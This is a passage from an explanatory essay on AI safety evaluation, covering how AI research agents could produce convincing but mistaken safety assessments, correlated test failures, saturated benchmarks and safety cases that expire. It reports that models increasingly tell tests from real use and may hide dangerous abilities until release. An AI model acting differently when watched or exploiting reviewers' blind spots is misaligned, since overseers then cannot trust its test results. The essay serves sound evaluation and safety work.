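Fable 5 appears to have done much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If these 74 were among the 92, as they appear to have been, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, for same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. This weakness is narrower than poor judgement in general, and developers may be able to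 correct it.

### If dangerous abilities arrive before good judgement

AI could become very good at improving AI, or at breaking into computers, while still being poor at judging safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this order. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually train one, measure it and try again, but those who want an aligned model can't safely release it to find out whether it will cause a disaster. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how honestly the model behaves in tests, and decide how much that evidence shows.

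Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that AI research agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. Training teaches agents to produce work that people approve of, so where people's judgement is systematically wrong, the mistakes that survive will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers would not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

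Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss the flaw about 0.03% of the time. But suppose they all rely on one assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and all miss the flaw when that assumption is false. If it is false 5% of the time, all five tests miss the flaw at least 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often. Each test still has a 20% failure rate, so examining the tests one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

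Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them, but a company that wrongly concluded that a powerful system was aligned might not be able to correct its mistake. The case Bowkis and colleagues make that AI would worsen these problems rests mostly on argument, and nobody has yet measured how much harder errors are to catch when AI does the research.

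If dangerous abilities do come first, the scarce resource will be the time of people who can judge research. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote up 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to review at an hour each. People would do better to leave the first sorting to benchmarks and spend their time on decisions that benchmarks can't make, such as which failures to test for and whether the evidence as a whole justifies a release. If people can't keep up, a company has to hold back the system or release it on evidence that no one has judged properly.

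### When a weakness closes or a test misses an ability

A company can also be wrong about where the AI is weaker than people. Suppose it still sends every picture question to an employee who gets 80% right, although the AI's accuracy on pictures has risen from 59% to 90%. If a tenth of the questions include pictures, the company loses one percentage point of accuracy overall, though this is easy to fix.

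The consequences are worse if the company relied on the weakness to prevent harm. In March 2026 it might have argued that an AI agent could do little damage in an unfamiliar computer system because models could not work out unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, but that GPT-6 Astra had passed 60% in the standard setup by early September. The company's argument would have lost its main support in less than six months.

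The same model did almost perfectly with software that preserved its reasoning, so a tester using only the standard setup would have recorded a weakness that different software could remove. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers therefore have to try seriously to bring it out, with the tools and software a determined user might add.

Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

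Some tests become too easy. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into attacks, OpenAI's previous leading model for such work scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The next model can't score higher, so the test can no longer measure growth in this ability. OpenAI also used a harder test, on which the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, and built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. Using recent flaws also makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Repeated measurement therefore requires new tests as well as reruns of old ones.

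### A safety argument that expires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on something the system can't do, it should state five things:

1. the harm in question and the abilities it requires
2. the ability that the system lacks
3. how testers measured that weakness, when, and with which tools
4. who or what else could supply the missing ability
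5. when the argument expires

A hypothetical company sells an agent for managing office computers. The company argues that the agent could not take over a customer's network on its own, because a skilled person would need 64 hours to do so. In tests, the agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and hardly any that take 64. The company expects this eight-hour time horizon to double every four months.

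On that forecast, the agent's horizon will not reach 64 hours for a year, so a yearly test might seem sufficient. But the horizon marks a 50% chance of success, and much smaller chances matter if the agent can try repeatedly. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and 20 attempts are independent of one another, its chances are:

| Months since the test | Time horizon | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 20 |
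|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 0.4% | 8% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 6% | 72% |
| 8 | 32 hours | 25% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 64 hours | 50% | Over 99.9% |

Real agents may do worse than this on very long tasks, and their attempts may all fail for the same reason. Even so, the argument becomes weak long before the headline figure reaches 64 hours. An 8% chance may already be too high for a company that runs thousands of agents. If the company accepts that chance, it should retest the agent well within four months, and sooner if it changes the model or gives it new tools.

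The safety case expires on the date of the retest, whatever result the company expects. If the weakness is still there, the company can write a new case with new figures and a new date. Otherwise, the company has to find another reason to believe the agent is safe, or stop using it for that job.
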